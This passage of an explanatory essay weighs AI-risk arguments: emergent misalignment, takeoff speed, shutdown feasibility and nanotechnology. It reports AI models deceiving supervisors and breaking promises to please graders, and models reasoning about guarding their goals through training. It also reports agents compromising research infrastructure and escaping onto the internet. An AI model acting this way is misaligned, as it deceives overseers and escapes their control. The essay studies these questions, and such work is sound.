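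The size of the effect varies a lot. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, gave acceptable answers more than 95 per cent of the time before training on wrong advice, and misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time afterwards. The misaligned answers were most frequent on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training material. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six models trained on bad advice changed significantly, giving misaligned answers 18 per cent of the time. The researchers had mixed ordinary conversations into the training, which seems to have suppressed the effect in the other five.

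It is also fairly easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model that had turned malicious after training on insecure code, and its malicious answers disappeared after they trained it on 200 harmless examples. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks developers can correct mistakes as they find them, but if a model's character changes this easily, it can presumably change back.

These models only answered questions and did not try to enslave anybody. A model may say that AIs should rule people without being any more likely to try it. When Wang and colleagues trained models on real coding tasks that allowed cheating, they found more deception and more attempts to undermine oversight, but no general malice.

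### Wanting the task or wanting the reward

Behaviour in a test can also mislead, because different goals can lead to the same action. The two minds in Yudkowsky's sponge example act alike until their beliefs change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

Researchers wanted to know whether reinforcement learning had taught OpenAI's model o3 to pursue its grader's approval instead of what its developers intended. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers during training. Normally nobody can tell the two goals apart, because the grader approves of what the developers intended. So the researchers made copies of the model and changed what each copy believed.

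One copy learned from invented documents that graders reward finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another learned the reverse. They put these claims into the training and not into the instructions for the task, because a model might disbelieve the instructions or guess that it was in a test. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. They did this with an earlier and a later version from the same training run:

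| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was mostly honest when it thought honesty would be rewarded. When it thought finishing the task would be rewarded, it was mostly dishonest, even though it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It often stated this choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

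Højmark and colleagues used 14 coding tests to check whether more training had simply made the model more responsive to whatever the documents described. The tests involved trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Over the course of training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, but its behaviour changed much less when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat on tests changed its behaviour by an average of 86 points in response to the grader's supposed wishes, compared with 33 for the original.

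This is much better evidence about what a model wants than its opinions about ruling the world, because when the model's beliefs change, its behaviour still follows the supposed goal. But these versions of o3 were trained for capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't apply directly to the models people use. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to certain kinds of situation, since a model that thinks about graders during a coding task may not do so in an ordinary chat.

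The experiment can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both will try to please the grader while there is one. If the grading stops, a model that wanted approval for its own sake has no goal left to pursue, and nobody knows what it will do. A model that wanted approval as a means can turn to its real goal. Either way, the model needs people only because they control its rewards, which protects people only weakly, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave in 2001.

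Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. Working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every training task, whereas a trick for one kind of task helps only there. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments like this one and to address the cause of a bad trait instead of its symptoms.

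### A model that thinks about its own training

Bostrom predicted that an intelligent agent would try to keep its final goals. To do this during training, a model would first have to recognise that its present actions could change its later goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might use its answers for further training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it took into account what kind of agent it wanted to be when deciding what to do. It did this without being asked, in tasks that didn't mention training.

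In the examples Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seemed to think that it was protecting goals its developers wanted it to have. Bostrom had this reassuring case in mind in 2003. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well only until its training was over. Their best guess is that the model's habit of thinking about training grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If so, GLM-5.3 may have no deep attachment to its goals, and may have developed the habit because thinking about how people would judge its answers had been rewarded. They noticed the habit while reading transcripts, so they have no comparison like the one with o3. To test whether the model really protects its goals, somebody would have to change its beliefs about the effects of training and see whether its actions changed.

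### Results that would count for each side

The o3 experiment would be most informative if it were repeated on several generations of finished models, after safety training. If the 78-point difference shrank towards zero as models became more capable, that would strongly support the view of people like Halevy, who expected friendliness to be fairly simple once machines were intelligent. If the difference persisted after safety training and kept growing, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that training produces goals developers didn't choose. A small difference would be weaker evidence if the models had recognised that they were being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that some did, including one that chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that.

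To test for convergent subgoals, researchers could instead train agents on harmless goals, using material with no stories about rebellious machines, and then give them a chance to gain resources or prevent changes to their goals. If the agents regularly took that chance when it served their goals, and did so more often as they became better planners, Omohundro's argument would look much stronger. If capable agents usually ignored the chance, Gallow's doubts would apply to trained machines as well as those with randomly chosen goals. A model's villainous answers would be weak evidence either way, because it can copy them from human writing.

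Repairs are also worth testing on stronger models. Training on the 200 harmless examples removed malicious answers even to questions unlike the training material. If repairs continue to work this broadly, developers have a good chance of correcting a bad goal before the model can stop them. But if a stronger model improves only in situations that resemble the repair, it has probably kept its original goal and learned when to behave well.

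## Would there be time to notice and correct a mistake?

Developers can retrain a model that turns out to have bad goals, but only if they find out while they still control it. How long they have depends largely on how fast it is improving. In a hard takeoff, AI reaches superintelligence within hours or weeks. *Intelligence explosion*, an article on the website LessWrong, describes this as progress at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, so people have time to watch, argue and fix problems.

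### Why Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky made his main case in "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001), which describes the kind of machine his treatise on friendliness was meant to keep safe. People can't read their own neurons, let alone rewrite them, but a seed AI could study its own program, change a part, test the result and keep the change if it worked. It could also expand onto more computers, whereas people can't double the size of their brains. Yudkowsky argued that it would be fast too, comparing processors that run at two billion cycles a second with synapses that fire about 200 times a second. A mind that gained the full ten-million-fold speedup would do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

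The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the brain does so much at once. It has something like 100 trillion synapses, which could handle 20 quadrillion signals a second between them. A single 2-gigahertz processor that dealt with one signal per cycle would need nearly four months to do one second of the brain's work. The speed is therefore available only to a machine that has an enormous amount of hardware or needs far fewer steps than a brain does. (It is also easy to get carried away with such figures. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, from the former Singularity Institute, claims that a simulated brain running a million times faster than normal would do more thinking in a second than a person does in 31 years. The right figure is about twelve days.)

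On a mailing list in September 1998, Yudkowsky had given a more abstract reason to expect sudden jumps. He argued that each increase in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to find the next increase or it doesn't. The AI would therefore improve rapidly until it reached a bottleneck and then stall, and any slow improvement would have to come from human help or added computing power. Robin Hanson asked what he was basing this on, if not on other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky's answer, which Hanson (1998) quotes in *Singularity*, was basically "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

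That isn't much of an answer, since nobody had built such a system. But his remark about human help still matters. AI has improved fairly smoothly in recent years, mostly through human work and new data centres. If Yudkowsky is right, this smooth progress is a poor guide to what will happen once AI does the work itself.

His favourite comparison was a nuclear chain reaction, which he used several times in his 2008 debate with Hanson, as *Why AI may not foom* points out. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the one before, so the reaction took about 1,150 generations to double. Because a few of the neutrons emerge seconds late, the average generation lasted roughly a tenth of a second. The reaction therefore doubled every two minutes, and Fermi had plenty of time to stop it. If the neutrons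 released immediately had produced the same growth per generation on their own, the reaction would have doubled in about a second. Whether people can intervene therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much growth it produces.

### A simple model of the feedback

Let I be a machine's ability to do AI research, starting at 1, and let t be the time in years. A common model of the feedback is:

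dI/dt = c × I^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which the machine's ability grows. The constant c sets the overall pace, here 1 per year, and p determines how much a gain in ability helps with finding the next improvement. If p is 0, it doesn't help at all. If p is 1, doubling the machine's ability doubles the speed of improvement, and if p is 2, doubling its ability quadruples the speed.

| p | Ability after one year | Ability after ten years |
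|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | diverges as the tenth year ends |
| 2 | diverges as the first year ends | |

With p = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 after six months and 10 after about eleven, then grows without bound as the year ends. With p = 0.5, it is (1 + t/2)², which gives a 36-fold gain in a decade and always stays finite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a curve that does can only describe events until some limit stops the growth.

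The three middle rows suggest that an explosion could be hard to see coming. After a year they are almost impossible to tell apart, but after ten years one gives about a thousandfold gain and another has no limit.

Hanson illustrated the p = 2 case with an engineer whose job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter, and whose job never gets harder. An engineer who is twice as smart finishes in half the time, and the 1 per cent is twice as large a gain, so its intelligence grows four times as fast. If the job becomes twice as hard whenever the engineer becomes twice as smart, p falls to 1. If it gets harder more quickly than that, p is below 1 and there is no explosion. People who disagree about p therefore mostly disagree about how quickly improvements become harder to find.

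In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that diminishing returns would have to be exactly right for self-improvement to proceed at a pace people could follow. The equation doesn't support this by itself, because every value of p from 0 to just below 1 gives growth without an explosion. But the pace also depends on c, which fast transistors would increase. If c is 1 per day instead of 1 per year, even p = 0.5 takes ability from 1 to 36 in ten days and to more than 33,000 in a year. People could therefore miss their chance to correct a mistake even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

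The equation also treats improvement as continuous, when in practice one AI has to design, train and test the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, shows how much this matters. If p is 2 and each round takes a year, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four years, instead of becoming infinite within the first year. It can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. That is unlikely, since training and testing take some time on any computer. Long rounds are only partly reassuring. Each new model gives people a chance to stop and examine it, but in this example there would be no model with an ability between 42 and 1,806.

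The length of a round of improvement depends on what the AI is improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, improves chip technology or produces more chips. Software has the shortest delays, because a company can train a new model on chips it already owns, while a chip factory takes years to build. A takeoff within weeks would therefore have to come almost entirely from software.

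There is also no agreed scale for I. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo scale, but exponentially if you measure their odds of beating a fixed opponent. So a claim about p means little without a scale. The number of months between two recognisable levels of ability is the same on any scale, and it is more useful to someone who wants to correct a mistake.

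### Hanson's case for gradual growth

In *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of replies, Hanson objected mainly that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and later years of schooling add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Computers made chip designers far more productive for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the designs were getting harder too.

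Hanson also thought people confused a one-time jump in output with faster growth. If all of a company's calculations suddenly take half as long, it produces more, but its output need not keep growing faster afterwards. On a mailing list, he added that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. This shows that thinking speed isn't the only thing that matters, but much faster minds could still make a big difference.

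In the same collection, Max More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything much smarter. He argued that very fast minds would still have to wait for experiments and cooperate with slower people. He also pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't worked out how to raise it. This is a reasonable warning, but Yudkowsky was relying on an AI's ability to copy itself and edit its own mind, and human scientists can do neither.

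Hanson did expect growth to speed up eventually. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he estimated that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half. A new technology could make this happen sooner only if it greatly raised the return on even the worst investment the world was expected to make. By 2008 he thought machine intelligence might make the economy double in weeks or months. He mainly denied that a single project would suddenly leave everyone else behind.

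Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company claims its tools improve one another so well that it will soon take over much of the economy, and it asks for your money. Most investors would be sceptical. Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s hoped his team's computer tools would help it build better ones. The tools were brilliant, but Engelbart's laboratory didn't take over anything. Its ideas spread, and other people developed them.

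Yudkowsky replied with the example of human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have fairly similar brains, but only humans build cities, so he argued that a modest change in design can have an enormous effect. Hanson thought humans had pulled ahead mainly because language let them share innovations. If he is right, an AI that doesn't share its discoveries loses much of that benefit, unless it has enough copies of itself to form a society.

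Developments since 2008 favour Hanson on some points. The leading systems came from huge investment by several companies that have stayed fairly close in capability, rather than from a small team with one decisive insight. But one general method produced a wide range of abilities, which fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than the idea of an economy that trades many specialised tools. Neither point settles what will happen when AI does most of the research.

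In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that leading philosophical defences of the intelligence explosion, by David Chalmers and Bostrom, rely on growth assumptions that they don't support well enough. The sort of evidence he has in mind is a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which found that keeping up Moore's law had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

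That is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. But over the same period the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the workforce could have grown far more than 18-fold, and progress might well have accelerated. The figures therefore support Hanson if people do the research, and possibly Yudkowsky if machines do, though they don't cover factories or experiments.

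### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 170 tasks to test 12 models from 2019 to 2025, and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. People and extra computing power were responsible for most of that growth, so it doesn't measure p, although it resembles the p = 1 row of the table.

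More recent figures come from inside the companies. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may be illusory, because researchers changed which tasks they gave the agents and may have learned what the agents were good at. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

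None of these figures measures how much faster the research is going. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out, and estimated that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

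This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is real, but it comes from one company and has no control group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

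If the pace doubles and stays there, everything arrives sooner, but there is no explosion. An explosion requires the multiple to keep rising, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from rising over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is indeed naive, since a year of noisy data can't separate the middle rows of the table, but for the same reason the data can't rule out his forecast.

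Falling costs allow more AI agents to contribute to the feedback. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If most of that drop comes from efficiency rather than lower profit margins or cheaper chips, a company could run several times as many equally capable agents on the same machines a year later.

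### Does computing power set the limit?

More agents are useful only if they have something to do. AI researchers learn what works mainly by training models, which ties up chips. Suppose a project spends 80 per cent of its time on thinking and programming and 20 per cent waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking and programming instantaneous, the waiting would remain, so the project would be only five times faster. If waiting took up half the time, the project would be twice as fast, however clever the AI became.

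Someone who expects a fast takeoff will reply that cleverer researchers need fewer experiments, because they can pick better ones, try ideas on small models first and notice sooner when a run is failing. The disagreement is about how far thinking can replace computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Thinking and computing replaced each other easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. The first result would allow an intelligence explosion driven by software alone and the second mostly rules it out, but the data weren't enough to show which was right.

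Besides computing, the agents' judgement and the time people need to check their work could also limit the pace. In November, OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas they sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights. Checking can also lag behind release. OpenAI released a batch of AI-written mathematics on 6 October and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. If agents produce improvements faster than people can check them, people will have to either slow the agents down, which would make the takeoff slower, or stop checking, which would make it more dangerous.

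### Could people just switch it off?

A sceptic might say that the speed hardly matters because someone can always shut the AI down. Yudkowsky's table of assumptions allowed forecasters, but not designers, to count on this. It's a good objection to anyone who thinks a misbehaving AI is automatically a catastrophe. OpenAI did something similar on 20 July 2026, when it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that some training resumed later under tighter security, while reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

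People noticed, acted and coped with the inconvenience. But Yudkowsky and his co-writers say that agents escaped from OpenAI onto the internet in May. If both accounts describe the same incident, the agents had about two months before anyone shut the service down. Today's agents couldn't do anything irreversible in that time, but a two-month delay would be far too long in a hard takeoff.

People need a warning if they are to use the switch in time. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* suggested in 2008 that they would get years or decades of warning, because an AI would have to be able to rewrite an AI textbook before it could take off. That has held up fairly well, since capable models have been public for four years. But people have no agreed signal for when to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's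 models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after that date.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and confidential statements. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In the confidential version, it thought it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. A doubling isn't much use as a warning sign if the people closest to the research can't tell whether it has happened.

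People must also be willing to act, and whoever switches off an AI falls behind competitors who don't. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and wants mandatory safety rules as well. In November Pachocki proposed common limits that each company would promise not to cross until it was better at understanding and monitoring its models. One measure used to set these limits would be pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training.

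Limits of this kind would help because people would agree on them before anyone was under pressure. But a model can become much more capable during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, without any change in its pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports shared measures, and he has published Anthropic's own figures, but he thinks pretraining loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

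Finally, people have to be able to manage without the machine. Kaczynski worried about a whole society that couldn't, but a research laboratory could reach that point much sooner. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. People who value the agents that much will want very good evidence before turning them off.

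Keeping the machine in a sealed computer would make the switch more reliable, but MIRI argues that its owners would be tempted to connect it because it could then do more for them. Companies now routinely give agents access to the internet for this reason. In a few role-plays that began in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and sometimes persuaded the other player to let it out. And a switch stops only the copies it controls, so another laboratory's machine would keep running. (For what an escaped machine could do, see "Could it gain physical power through nanotechnology or some unforeseen means?")

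### Signs of a fast or a slow course

METR's multiple is the most useful number to watch. If the pace at Anthropic goes from twice the old rate to four times and then eight in successive years, and other companies show the same pattern, a fast takeoff will look much more likely. If the multiple stays near 2 while agents take over most of the work, it will look as though Hanson was right that easy improvements run out.

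A company could test the computing bottleneck more directly by holding its research computing fixed for six months, greatly increasing the number of agents and seeing whether software improved faster. A large gain would mean that thinking can replace experiments. Otherwise, the supply of chips would limit the pace of improvement, and governments can monitor chips.

The gap between the leading AI company and its rivals would help settle the 2008 debate. If Hanson is right, companies will stay fairly close as AI does more of the research, because ideas and staff move between them. If one company's internal models pulled years ahead of the rest within a few months, Yudkowsky's view would look much stronger, though outsiders might not find out until the company chose to tell them.

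In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. The first two are most informative together. If AI's share of the work rises and people still catch and reverse its mistakes quickly, there is probably time to correct a bad goal. If people take longer to notice mistakes as that share rises, the time is shrinking, even if the models are improving no faster than before.

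## Could it gain physical power through nanotechnology or some unforeseen means?

Even if nobody corrects a machine's bad goal in time, the machine still needs a way to act on it in the physical world. It needs a weapon or some other hold over people to harm them, and if it is to do without them, it also needs a replacement for their work, since people run the power stations, mine the ore and make the chips. An AI that permanently cut off the world's electricity in 2026 would kill a great many people, but it would soon stop working too. Molecular nanotechnology mattered so much to the argument in 2001 because it seemed to offer both a weapon and a replacement for human industry.

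### Assemblers and the arithmetic of copying

The assembler Drexler imagined would hold a reactive molecule in exactly the right place until it bonded to the object under construction. By repeating this many times, it could build the object to a plan. Living cells already do something similar with ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins according to genetic instructions. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, quotes Drexler as writing that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

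One assembler would be nearly useless by itself. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would take about 1.6 trillion years to build a kilogram of diamond. Drexler therefore wanted assemblers to build more assemblers. He estimated that a self-copying machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he allowed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, a billion-atom machine would copy itself in about 17 minutes.

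In ten hours, one machine working alone would make 36 copies. But the copies would make copies too, so the number would double every 1,000 seconds:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

After ten hours there would be about 69 billion machines. If they were mostly carbon, they would weigh about 1.4 milligrams in total. About eight hours later they would weigh a tonne, and before the end of the second day they would weigh more than the Earth, provided they never ran out of materials.

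The replicators would run out of material before they outweighed the Earth. Some bacteria copy themselves about as fast in good conditions, and they haven't outweighed it either. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also describes a design in which replicators float in a bath of special chemicals that supplies the molecules they need. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo points out that even bacteria depend on other organisms for food. He thinks the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly, and he suspects that a replicator able to live on almost anything would also have to be slow. He also raises the possibility that no arrangement of, for example, ten million carbon atoms can copy itself. Bacteria prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but machinery made of diamond might not be able to.

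### "Gray goo"

Drexler warned in 1986 that tough replicators able to eat almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People called this the "gray goo" problem. Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to calculate how fast replicators could destroy the biosphere.

Copying speed turned out not to be much of a limit. Freitas estimated that all living things together weigh about five trillion tonnes and that 23 per cent of this is carbon. If one replicator could build its own mass in 100 seconds, and every new part started work as soon as it was finished, the growing population would use up the carbon in a little over two hours. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need more than three weeks to spread around the world, but releasing them at a million evenly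 spaced places could cut this to 40 minutes. The designs of the time also called for more sulphur than living things contain, which might slow the copying as much as 41-fold, but the replicators would still finish in under four days.

Heat is a much more serious limit. Freitas assumed that taking living matter apart and rebuilding it would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram, or 5 × 10²³ joules for all life on Earth. Doing this in two hours would release heat nearly 400 times as fast as the Earth receives it from the sun. Freitas calculated that it would take about 20 months if the replicators warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, which he thought was near the level that people would immediately detect. Even at that pace, the replicators would give off heat at roughly 800 times humanity's rate of energy use in 1998, based on figures in Freitas (1999), *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. He concluded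 that faster replicators would be easier to detect, and that careful monitoring would give people time to respond.

But noticing the goo wouldn't necessarily stop it. Peter McCluskey replied that replicators wouldn't have to convert everything. They could turn a tenth of the living matter they met into copies and store the rest, which would be just as dead. He thought this would let the destruction spread about ten times faster for the same heat. On a mailing list in January 2001, Yudkowsky added that heat would be harder on the defenders. Attacking machines could release as much heat as they liked, but defending machines would have to avoid burning what they were protecting, such as a leaf. Another participant thought most such calculations were "largely bogus", because it was too early to know how much energy the machines would use. If they turned out to be as efficient as living cells,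 they would be harder to detect.

Freitas thought replicators of this kind were so hard to design that they were very unlikely to arise by accident. His argument does not rule out a superintelligence building them on purpose, though it is hard to see why one would want gray goo. Machines it could control would be more useful to it, since uncontrolled ones might consume its computers.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

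Some chemists thought assemblers were impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to control every atom near a chemical reaction to control the reaction itself, and would need a separate finger for each atom. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

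*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about whether such machines could be built. Drexler replied that he had never proposed assemblers with fingers for handling individual atoms. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay attached to their neighbours, so the machine has to position only the molecules. He argued that assemblers would no more need fingers than enzymes and ribosomes do.

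Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but wrote that they work in water and that living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that an assembler working without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that he had a factory in mind, not a living thing. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together, and holding them in position would prevent most of the unwanted reactions. He added that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes.

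Smalley still objected that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was "very, very short".

Drexler was right about the fingers, since Smalley had refuted a machine that nobody was proposing. Smalley also exaggerated the need for water. Chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. But Smalley's final objection is much better. A factory that can make another factory needs a large set of reactions that almost never go wrong. Drexler had calculations for them but no working example, and only experiments could show how many such reactions exist.

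Smalley was also annoyed about the effect on the public. He had read 30 essays by Texas schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". Drexler quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. So far, Drexler's side does seem to have underestimated the time needed.

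### The 2006 review and Joy's forecast

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a wider review of American nanotechnology research, came close to being one. The committee found that the technical arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated and the necessary tools did not exist. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

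The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. The examples are well chosen, because the Soviet Union launched a satellite 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator.

Errors are a good example of what nobody could predict. The committee pointed out that in simple self-assembly, where parts drift together by themselves, the chance of a mistake grows with the number of parts. If Drexler's billion-atom replicator misplaced one atom in a million, each copy would have about 1,000 faults. To have a 90 per cent chance of making a perfect copy, it could misplace only about one atom in ten billion. Real machines and living cells cope by correcting errors and carrying spare parts, and Drexler planned for both, but these features would also make the replicator more complicated to copy.

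Researchers have made some progress in placing atoms. The committee described an Australian group that had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. In 2012 Michelle Simmons, a member of the group, and her colleagues reported a working transistor based on one such atom. But these laboratory methods are slow. The committee calculated that if the smallest features in mass production halved about every five years, factories would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, in the mid-2040s.

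In 2000, Joy expected assemblers within 20 years. Nearly 27 years after his essay, nobody has built one. This shows that they are harder to make than he thought, or that fewer people have tried, but not that they are impossible. American nanotechnology funding went mostly to new materials, electronics and medicine, so the world hasn't made an all-out attempt to build one.

### Factories instead of goo

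By 2003 Drexler was advocating desktop nanofactories, which would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", instead of the free-floating replicators he had described earlier. Their small parts would make them very productive, because an arm a million times shorter than a human one can make a million times as many movements per second when its tip moves at the same speed. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued that manufacturers would never need a self-replicating machine that could survive in the wild, and that governments should ban anyone from building one.

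A nanofactory is much less likely to cause an accident than an assembler in *Engines of Creation*. It sits on a desk and needs special materials and a power supply, so it can't spread on its own any more than a lathe can. But Drexler also thought nanofactories could build more nanofactories, so whoever controlled them could still gain power quickly. If a one-kilogram factory took a day to build another, and every new factory did the same, there would be about a million tonnes of them after 30 days.

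That would be hard to hide. In one day, the last doubling would take half a million tonnes of materials and the electricity to process them. People would have a chance to notice the deliveries, unless the factories could dig up their own materials and collect their own energy.

Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed this kind of self-sufficiency in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a group with sufficiently advanced nanotechnology could stop trading with everyone else and keep growing. Hanson's usual point was that innovations come from all over the economy. This is a strong objection if the group consists of people with an early nanofactory, because they would still need chips, tools and ideas from outside. It is weaker against a superintelligence that could supply the ideas itself.

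### A route through proteins

Yudkowsky described how an AI might get nanotechnology in his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In his scenario, the AI designs proteins, gets people to unwittingly help produce them, and uses them to make primitive nanotechnology, which then makes a better version. He imagined this taking about a week once the AI could predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence (the protein folding problem). If the AI thought a million times faster than a person, a week would give it the equivalent of about 19,000 years of human thinking.

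Yudkowsky called the result "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on a large scale without waiting for people. An AI that had it wouldn't need robot armies or blackmail. It could also, as he argued in 2001, use the matter in people's bodies for something else without hating anyone.

The scenario begins with proteins in water, where Smalley agreed that precise chemistry works. It then has to move beyond biology, which he thought impossible. Drexler had also suggested in 2003 that engineers should start with simple molecular machines in solution and use them to make better ones, but he expected this to require a large, coordinated engineering effort rather than something that could be done in a week.

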